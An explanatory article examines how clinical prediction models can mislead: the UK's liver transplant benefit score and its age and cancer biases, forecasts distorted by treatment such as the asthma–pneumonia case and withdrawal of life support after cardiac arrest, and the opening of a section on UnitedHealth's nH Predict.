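M1 is the average number of days that patients like this one would live in the next five years without a transplant. M2 is the average number they would live in the five years after receiving this liver. Neither can exceed 1,826 days, or five years. If 80% of such patients survive all five years and the other 20% die halfway through on average, the forecast is 0.8 × 1,826 + 0.2 × 913, or about 1,643 days.

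NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains how the statisticians built the forecasts. They fitted M1 to 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and M2 to 3,484 transplants from the same years. Both forecasts use Cox regression. It starts from a baseline curve, which gives the share of reference patients still alive at each time t, and adjusts it for the individual patient:

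share alive at t = (baseline share at t)^r.

Here r is the patient's death rate divided by the reference patient's. If 80% of reference patients are alive after a year, 64% of patients with r = 2 are.

M1 is the harder forecast because it concerns life without a transplant, and most people on the list get one. Under the old rules, the sickest tended to get theirs first, so their records of life without a transplant stop when their risk of death is high. If the statisticians had treated these patients like any others whose follow-up ended early, the waiting list would have looked safer than it was. Instead, they gave more weight to similar patients who were still waiting. If three of four similar patients have had a transplant, the one who remains counts as four. This works only if the records include whatever led doctors to choose the other three.

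### The five-year cap

The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. The choice greatly affects younger patients, as two hypothetical cases show. Both patients have a 10% chance of dying during the operation, and neither would live more than five years without it.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival without a transplant | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
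| Further life if the operation succeeds | 15 years | 40 years |
| Average survival with a transplant, first five years only | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Average survival with a transplant, whole life | 13.5 years | 36 years |
| Benefit over five years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 12.5 years | 33.5 years |

With the cap, the 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain 21 years more over a lifetime. The cap excludes nearly all of the younger patient's gain, but her better survival on the waiting list still counts fully against her.

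A somewhat longer cap would not help her. Over ten years the benefits would be 8.0 and 6.5 years, the same gap as before, and the order would change only if the cap exceeded about 17 years. Real patients of 62 die at many different ages, so the order would change sooner for them. Still, the seven patient groups behind PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) asked the transplant service to give more weight to years beyond the fifth, and a modest extension might help them little.

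Real patients' scores follow the same pattern. In 2024, Attia, Stutchfield and others modeled the score using the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The median predicted benefit was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,599 days for the older and 1,573 for the younger. Predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger, and this difference accounted for nearly all of the gap in benefit.

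In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the scheme mostly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit. The cap gives almost everyone a predicted survival of about 4.5 years after a transplant, so M2 hardly affects the ranking. They also quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would underestimate how much younger patients gain.

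The lifetime figures also have a weakness, because they treat this liver as each patient's only chance. If the 62-year-old will die before the next suitable liver arrives and the 30-year-old can wait for it, giving the first liver to the older patient may save both. Giving it to the younger patient yields 36 + 1 = 37 years in total. Giving it to the older patient yields 13.5 years, plus at least 36 if the younger patient gets a later liver and 2.5 if she does not. Treating the older patient first therefore yields more expected years in total when the younger patient's chance of a later liver is above about 63%.

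That chance is realistic for an average patient. In each year since 2018, between 59% and 74% of adults who joined the list had a transplant within twelve months. But older patients who join later will keep being offered livers ahead of a young patient whose score stays low, so her chance may be well below average.

### Cancer as an apparent advantage

Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list when a patient's record was changed from no cancer to cancer and everything else stayed the same. This fault made the patient seem to need a transplant less.

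The transplant service had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer. Adding a tumor to a patient's record switched the patient to a different model, with its own baseline curve and weights, rather than adding a risk to the same calculation. The patients used to fit the cancer model had healthier livers on average. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 µmol/L, compared with 57 in the other group. There were also far fewer of them, 660 with complete records compared with 3,859.

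The baseline curves were unstable as well. Both models included the year a patient joined the list, and the software had to assign new patients to one of the old years. It scored a patient who joined in 2019 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. A second paper with the same title, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports simulations of the effect. A cancer patient came top of the list for 26 of about 556 livers when the cancer baseline was 2009, and for 104 when only that year was changed to 2011.

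This is group miscalibration, by diagnosis instead of race. A wrong baseline curve shifts all cancer patients' scores up or down together, so their order relative to each other stays the same. A statistician who checked only how well the scores ranked patients within each group would see no problem. The error appeared only when the software compared a cancer patient with somebody scored by the other model, which it did for every liver. A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective is a better-known case of an implausible forecast, but its developers caught the error before doctors used the model.

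According to Narayanan and colleagues, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years. In 2018/19 they made up 21% of the simulated waiting list and received 12% of the livers. Presumably, some of those livers had first been offered to higher-ranked patients, whose doctors declined them.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers, and that early transplants often go badly for them because the cancer returns. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American data, gives some support to a lower priority for cancer patients. It concludes that patients without liver cancer usually gain more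 from a transplant because their livers work less well. But a difference between the average patients in each group cannot explain why the same patient, with the same failing liver, should expect to live longer after developing a tumor.

### The 2022 revision

The transplant service had always planned to update the models with newer patients. Its statisticians were surprised to find that adding patients up to 2016 while keeping the old baseline years made the cancer problem worse. A working group therefore ran 14 simulations of a year's livers and 1,194 patients. Four of the simulations show the choice the group faced.

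| Version | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Deaths and removals from the list | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 26 | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data, original baseline years | 15 | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest baseline years | 126 | 42 | 3,725 |
| Version chosen | 82 | 48 | 3,886 |

Patients counted as removals had become too ill for a transplant. In the same year, 61 patients actually died or left the list for that reason, more than in any simulation.

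The second version in the table had the most patient-years of all 14, but the group rejected it because it gave cancer patients too little priority. The group also rejected the third, which had the fewest deaths, because it gave cancer patients too much. The version it chose had 200 fewer patient-years than the original, a loss of about 5%, although this figure depends on which survival curves one believes. The group in effect gave up some predicted years of life to share livers more fairly between patients with different diagnoses.

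It set no such limit for age. People aged 17 to 39 made up 17% of the patients and received 16% of the livers in practice, but only 14% under the chosen version. The share going to people in their sixties rose from 37% to 43%. The working group attributed the shift to the higher priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older. It sent its recommendation to the Liver Advisory Group, where only the transplant centers and one representative for children can vote, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*.

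The new version also lacked the data to estimate survival in years three to five, because few patients are still on the list after two years. The statisticians replaced the baseline curves with simulated ones based on published studies. The doctors found these more plausible, but more than half of the five-year forecast now rests on assumptions that UK waiting-list data cannot confirm. The analysis that picked the predictors also left out the weighting for patients who had received transplants, which could make waiting look safer than it is.

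The revised score went live on October 4, 2022. On May 23, 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, the transplant service set the factor for being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, so it no longer affected a patient's score.

### Fewer deaths, and whose

The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from its developers. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared patients before and after the launch. In the first two years, the service used the score to offer 68% of the livers from brain-dead donors to adults and larger children on the ordinary list. Over that period, deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after transplantation did not worsen.

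The launch also replaced regional lists with a national one, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the scheme may have saved lives by measuring need better, by getting livers to very ill patients in regions that had been short of them, or both. Either could have happened even if the score measured benefit poorly.

Later figures are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has since ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after. The scheme's best years were clearly better than the old system and its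 worst were about the same. The pandemic and the supply of livers could account for much of the variation. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Attia, Stutchfield and others accept that deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term. They also report that livers moved from younger patients to older ones and that death rates evened out across the age range. This is a good result if the aim is to save the most lives, since the livers go to the people most likely to die without them, but not if the aim is to save the most years of life. In the earlier example, a transplant adds 33.5 years for the younger patient and 12.5 for the older one, so the scheme would have to save almost three older patients to make up for the years lost when one younger patient dies.

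A second dispute is over whether the waiting-list forecast is accurate for each age group. The two groups in the Edinburgh data had the same median scores on UKELD, which measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests, and on two foreign equivalents. But M1 predicted that the older group would survive less than a third as long as the younger group. Attia, Stutchfield and others warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate, although older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results.

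Age has a large effect on priority in any case. An older patient with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, could reach a score that usually brings an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems showed no such preference for older patients.

### Sarah Meredith and the lack of an override

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she discovered by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the National Health Service to explain the score, it repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She learned how heavily age counted from an online calculator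 built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who had co-written the letter about cancer, and his team.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that people under 40 could get a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received one by other routes.

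The reply disproves the claim that it was impossible, but 133 means little without a total. The ninety-month review counts 2,389 livers that went to named patients on the main list, or roughly 950 to 1,000 in three years. People aged 17 to 39 would have received about 14% of those livers, while they made up 17% of the patients in the 2018/19 simulations. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that younger patients were at a disadvantage but far from excluded from getting a liver, though it doesn't show how ill they had to become before receiving one.

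Doctors can decline a liver for their own patient, and often do (one patient had 34 offers), but they can't move a patient up the list. They have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the service offers these to a center, which picks the recipient. These livers made up 1,699 (26%) of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a scarring disease of the bile ducts, calls this route a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. Centers can use it as an informal override, but only when they happen to have a suitable liver.

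The UK also has a National Appeals Panel, which decides who may join the waiting list but not who comes first. Each of the seven transplant centers has one vote, the center bringing the appeal cannot take part, and approval takes four votes. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Of the adults who then had a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, slightly more than among recipients who had not needed an appeal. So doctors judging individual cases can pick patients who do well, but this doesn't show that they could rank hundreds of patients against one another, which is much harder.

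### Exception points in the United States

In the United States, the basic ranking of liver patients uses MELD, a score that uses blood tests to predict a patient's risk of dying without a transplant. The score misses some dangers, including a tumor that may soon spread too far for a transplant to help. A hospital can therefore ask the National Liver Review Board for exception points, which give the patient higher priority than the blood tests would.

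Human reviewers can deal with cases that a formula's designers did not foresee. A committee of the national transplant network, OPTN (2025), reviewed 48 cancer request forms on which hospitals had listed the treatment as histotripsy, which destroys tumors with ultrasound, or as "other". The following month's agenda for the board's subcommittee (OPTN, 2025) included the process for appealing the board's decisions, so a patient's doctors can challenge the reviewers' decisions as well as the score.

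*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* criticizes current American policy for using exception points to give all eligible liver cancer patients the same priority, largely regardless of how dangerous their tumors are. Patients with aggressive tumors more often drop off the list before a liver arrives. The UK score took account of the number and size of tumors but ranked cancer patients as a group too low, whereas the American policy gives them a reasonable share of livers.

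### Checking a predicted benefit

No one can observe the same patient's survival both with and without a transplant, so a predicted benefit of 1,300 days can't be checked directly and the two forecasts need separate tests. M2 is easier to test because the service can compare it with how long transplant recipients survive. Testing M1 requires the same kind of weighting as building it, in which patients who are still waiting represent similar patients who have had a transplant.

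*Prediction Under Interventions* develops such a test and applies it to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list from 2014 onward. For each person, the researchers estimate the risk of dying or becoming too ill within periods of up to three years, once assuming an immediate transplant and once assuming none at any time. The method could show whether a score like the UK's is calibrated, but the study tests models built on American data.

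*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* also presents a benefit score for cancer patients, with near-perfect calibration in a separate group of American patients. However, that calibration compares the score with another estimate of benefit. If both estimates share a mistaken assumption about survival without a transplant, they will match and still be wrong.

Even a perfect result on such tests would leave the cap in place. In the two-patient example, the younger patient comes second even though every five-year forecast is exactly right. Calibration measures how well the forecasts match the target, and the problem in that example is the choice of target.

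### The 2025 review

The British Liver Trust invited patients in March 2025 to contribute to a formal review of the scheme (*Your voice matters*, 2025). The seven patient groups asked the service to publish and peer-review the calculation, reconsider how it counts age, and include quality of life in it. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, said that after a couple of years on the list they had made plans to end their life.

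By September, the review committee had a draft. PSC Support's response describes its main recommendations:

- base the score on need, measured by more than the risk of death and possibly including quality of life;
- stop using age as an unadjusted variable;
- introduce an appeals process for priority at once;
- bring cancer and the unusual conditions into one system, with standard exception points for certain diagnoses;
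- give patients and doctors a tool to calculate the score.

Changing the score from benefit to need would not by itself help younger patients. In the example, the 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and the 30-year-old two and a half, so a score based only on need also puts the older patient first. The recommendation on age would help younger patients, because a score that ignores age ranks two patients with the same blood results equally. But if older patients do die sooner with those results, more of them will die waiting.

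An appeals process would let doctors raise facts that are not among the formula's 28 inputs. PSC Support argues that appeals can work only if patients can see their scores. It also points out that changes the service had agreed to make were still not in place after more than five years. It wants centers to keep control of the livers they now allocate until a new system has been shown to work.

In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the doctors who had reported the cancer fault in *The Lancet*.

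## Pneumonia admission and withdrawal of life support: forecasts shaped by treatment

Most people on the UK waiting list for a liver get a transplant, which makes it hard to estimate how long they would live without one. Forecasts built from medical records often have a similar problem. The records show how patients fared with the treatment they got, so a doctor who uses the forecast to choose a different treatment can't assume the same result. In pneumonia, researchers noticed the problem before a model was used on patients. It is harder to notice after cardiac arrest, because a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast.

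### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, also safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients.

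Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, but the project's doctors thought the lower death rate among patients with a history of asthma was probably real. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. They probably also notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk.

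Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 20% would die at home, and the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. A model that correctly gives these patients a 5% risk, based on past outcomes, would lead the hospital to send them home, where 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 50. Validating the model at a second hospital would not reveal the danger if that hospital also sent patients with asthma to intensive care. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk assessment*, the plan to send low-risk patients home depended on the assumption that a patient with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

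The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew how to correct a network's estimates for asthma, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what other patterns needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they got more aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let an analyst fix it by changing one weight.

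Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of model to 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they tried. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

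An expert can remove the dangerous estimate by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but this doesn't provide the correct estimate. If nearly every patient with asthma in the records got hospital care, the records can't show how such patients fare at home. Deleting the term gives them the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma, which is probably still too low. Inspection also works best on patterns that contradict what doctors believe, because they are unlikely to question a misleading pattern that looks plausible.

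### A forecast nobody can check

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a hypothetical patient called Hans, aged 62, whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he stays in a coma. Tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will ever find out. A bad rule for pneumonia would at least have led to unexpected deaths among patients with low scores.

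*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. The forecast changed only how Hans died if he would have died within weeks on life support, but it led to his death if he would have woken up, and his medical record looks the same in both cases.

Withdrawing life support because of a test result makes the test look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 comatose patients have a bad result on a brain test, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, all of them die and the test appears to have been right every time. A model trained on these patients would predict no chance of recovery for the next patient with the same result.

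Real records come close to this. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a 2026 hospital study, doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients because of a neurological forecast, and 68 of them died in hospital. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that patients died of brain injury after cardiac arrest almost only when doctors withdrew treatment. The doctors also limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

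The problem extends to other brain injuries. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* reports that doctors in a neurological intensive care unit limited treatment for a quarter of all patients, and that two thirds of these decisions were to withdraw it.

### How many patients might have recovered

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 specialists to estimate what continued treatment would have achieved. The study used the records of 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at one American center between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive.

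No one knows how the other 1,431 would have fared with full treatment. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological forecast. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors may have held back some treatments. Groups of three or four specialists reviewed each case, including the brain scans, and each specialist then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive.

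| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist | All specialists on the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64% in the first row is the share of patients for whom at least one member of a group was optimistic about recovery, not the share who would have recovered. If all 913 had exactly a 1% chance, continued treatment would have saved about nine of them. The median estimate was below 1%.

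The specialists may also have been too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, and their experience came from a field where a poor forecast often leads to withdrawal. The researchers slipped in 30 patients who had recovered, and no specialist gave any of them a 25% or lower chance of recovery. This shows that specialists can recognize patients with good prospects, but not whether patients they rated at 1% really had a 1% chance.

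Without such estimates, the data provide very little information. The share of the whole group that could have had a good outcome ranges from 26%, if none of the 1,431 patients could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have.

### Waiting longer and combining tests

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* that international guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making a forecast, since most patients who recover regain consciousness within three or four days. The guidelines also advise combining several kinds of evidence, such as reflexes, brain waves, scans and a blood marker of nerve damage.

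In practice, doctors often withdraw life support early. In Elmer's study, the median time from cardiac arrest to withdrawal for neurological reasons was 76 hours, and a quarter of these withdrawals came within 37 hours. The specialists gave lower chances of recovery to patients who had died within 72 hours, so the early decisions may have involved many of the clearest cases.

Some trials now set rules for withdrawing life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, does not allow doctors to withdraw it because of a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours, with exceptions such as irreversible failure of several organs. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes the forecast and gives no advice about withdrawal. This blinding keeps doctors' hopes for one treatment from affecting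 the forecasts, but it would not reveal a test that is equally misleading in both arms of the trial.

Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors keep treating them. Goetze and colleagues followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. In the first week, absent eye reflexes had wrongly indicated a poor outcome in 5 of 29 patients who later did well, and brain waves had done so in 2 of 19. By the end of the second week, the errors had fallen to 1 of 33 for eye reflexes and none of 20 for brain waves.

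Combining tests also helped predict outcomes. None of the 16 patients with two or more bad results at two weeks had a good outcome. One patient with two bad results in the first week recovered, and the patient's results were no longer bad by the second week. If doctors had withdrawn life support in the first week, the patient's death would have seemed to confirm a wrong forecast.

Studies elsewhere support this. Goetze and colleagues cite a Korean registry and an Italian study in which no patient with two bad test results recovered. Withdrawal of life support had little influence on the results in either setting. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whose doctors had kept them on life support despite poor findings.

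The German study had only 33 good outcomes, so a method that wrongly predicted a poor outcome for almost 10% of patients who could recover might still, by luck, have made no errors. The study also left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly with continued treatment, so probably few of them would have recovered.

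Forecasts made late and from several tests therefore seem fairly safe from this bias, but the same evidence does not support withdrawing life support early because of one bad result. Requiring two bad results leaves many families without a clear answer, however, because fewer than a quarter of the German patients with poor outcomes had two.

### A harmful rule that improves discrimination

Withdrawing life support almost guarantees the predicted death. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true less obviously, by lowering some patients' chances of survival. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens and when the usual accuracy checks miss it.

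In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It wants to treat fewer people because the treatment has side effects, so it decides to keep treating only the patients with the best expected survival. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, but their tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

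The following percentages are invented to fit the example, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Fast-growing tumors | Slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 50% | 70% |
| Six-month survival without it | 30% | 70% |
| Model's prediction, based on treated patients | 50% | 70% |
| Treatment if the hospital requires a prediction above 60% | No | Yes |
| Survival under the new rule | 30% | 70% |

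The rule causes 20 more deaths in the first group and prevents none in the second, whose patients still have the side effects of a treatment that doesn't prolong their lives. The model now looks better at ranking patients. In an appendix to the preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deaths with the lower one. Before the rule, these shares were 70 of 120 and 50 of 80, for an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards, both are 70 of 100, for an AUROC of 0.70.

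Calibration does reveal that something has changed, because the model predicts 50% survival for the first group and only 30% survive. But the usual response, recalibrating the prediction for this group to 30%, would make matters worse. The model would then have excellent calibration and better discrimination than before, but the harmful rule would remain the same. If the hospital later lowered its threshold to 40%, these patients would be treated again under the original prediction of 50%, but not under the recalibrated one.

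Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. In this example, such monitoring could lead to an update that entrenches the harm.

The same thing can happen in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may fall further. Later improvements in ECMO might help them, but the hospital's own records would never show this.

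*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that, when training a model, outcomes influenced by an earlier prediction should be given less weight. This would slow the feedback, but it can't supply missing data. If doctors withdraw treatment from every patient with a certain test result, there are no outcomes with continued treatment to give more weight to.

### When a rising AUROC is bad news

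Under some simplifying assumptions, the change in AUROC after a hospital adopts a rule shows whether the rule did harm, though a rise indicates harm only in some situations.

| Whom the new rule treats | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
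| Patients with a bad forecast | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy rule belongs in the first row. The pneumonia plan resembles the third row, if hospital care counts as the treatment. Sending patients with asthma home would have raised their death rate toward or above that of patients with higher scores, which would have lowered the AUROC. The fourth row includes the successful ward alerts, which look less accurate because they prevent the events they predict.

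A rule can harm patients while the AUROC rises, even when the treatments aren't unusual. In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found cases where the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. They recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model that a hospital adopted without a proper test may have done harm, not for approving new models.

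### Calibrated before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on past records and still calibrated after a hospital starts using it to decide on treatment, it has changed no decision that affected the predicted outcome.

The main step of the proof is short. For a given group of patients, let r₁ be the chance of the outcome with treatment and r₀ the chance without it. Let t be 1 if the hospital treats the group and 0 if it doesn't. Adopting the model changes the group's outcome rate by

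(t after − t before) × (r₁ − r₀).

For fast-growing tumors this is (0 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.2, the 20-point loss. A prediction that matched the group's rate before can match it afterwards only if the product is zero, which requires that the group's treatment stayed the same or that the treatment made no difference to the outcome.

The theorem assumes that the model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under the first assumption, each group gets its own score, but a real model gives many different patients the same score. If a change in treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points for half the patients with a score of 40% and lowers it by 10 points for the other half, the score stays calibrated even though every patient's chance of survival has changed.

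Real hospitals also rarely treat everyone or no one. Doctors already use their judgment and may ignore the model. The mix of patients can change too, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model in the spring of 2020, so a loss of calibration doesn't prove that the model changed anyone's outcome.

The paper calls a model useless for treatment decisions if it stays calibrated, which is too strong even in the paper's own example. Suppose the hospital stops radiotherapy for slow-growing tumors and continues it for fast-growing ones. Survival stays at 70% and 50%, so the model remains perfectly calibrated, yet 100 patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that didn't prolong their lives, as the hospital intended. The theorem covers only effects on the outcome the model predicts, which here is survival, so it doesn't account for the reduction in side effects.

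When a hospital changes treatment to save more lives, unchanged calibration is not evidence that the change worked, though it is commonly offered as reassurance. A successful change should make the old predictions wrong.

### Predicting the result of each treatment

The remedy is to predict the outcome separately for each option the doctor is considering. For fast-growing tumors, the model would give 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without, and for slow-growing ones 70% either way. A hospital with these numbers would treat patients with fast-growing tumors, because only they benefit from radiotherapy.

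Adding treatment to an ordinary model as one more input usually doesn't show what a patient's risk would be with and without it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a cardiovascular model from New Zealand that gives a woman who takes blood pressure medicine an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medicine entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The most likely reason is that doctors prescribe the medicine to people with a history of high blood pressure, and the model leaves out that history. A patient who stopped taking the medicine because of the lower number could be harmed.

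Building a model only on treated patients doesn't solve the problem either, because the model can't estimate a patient's chances without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict death among patients on ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received it, although 11 stated that their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

A large randomized trial avoids these biases because chance decides who gets the treatment. But trials often exclude the frailest patients and are usually too small to show how the benefit varies from person to person. Researchers who use ordinary records instead need much more than a list of predictors:

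- every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome;
- the dates when patients started and stopped treatment;
- enough similar patients who received each option.

The pneumonia records probably don't meet the last requirement for patients with asthma. The first requirement is also hard to meet, because records leave out much of what doctors notice, as in the TREWS study.

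Doctors may use even good predictions badly, so researchers also need to test the policy of using them. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues that a deployed prediction is itself an intervention and that developers should measure its full effects where people use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a cluster-randomized trial, in which some doctors or hospitals get the model, others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes.

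Such trials need about 6,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% if they randomize individuals, and more if they randomize whole hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a smaller measure for models already in use, in which some patients don't receive the treatment the model recommends, so that developers can train later versions on their outcomes. This is easier to justify when nobody knows whether following the model helps.

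Doctors could hardly withdraw life support from randomly chosen patients to see who would have recovered. A trial could compare hospitals that use a forecasting model with hospitals that don't, but it wouldn't show which of the patients who died after withdrawal could have woken up. Evidence on that has to come from patients whose doctors continue treatment despite a poor forecast.

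## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the laws on who must decide

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care after they leave the hospital. An insurer that stops paying for a nursing home stay on the forecast date can make the forecast come true, much as a doctor who withdraws life support can make a forecast of death come true. Patients and former employees say UnitedHealth treated the estimates as deadlines. The company says the estimates only help with planning.

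The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public program for older and disabled Americans. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility for a patient who has spent three days in the hospital and still needs daily nursing or therapy. Some nursing homes used to keep patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid for each day. Medicare Advantage insurers have the opposite incentive, since they save money when patients leave early.

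### From an average stay to a last day of payment

Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the model in a series for the news site STAT. A case manager at NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar patients in a database of 6 million and produces a six-page report with the expected recovery, hours of therapy, length of stay and discharge date.

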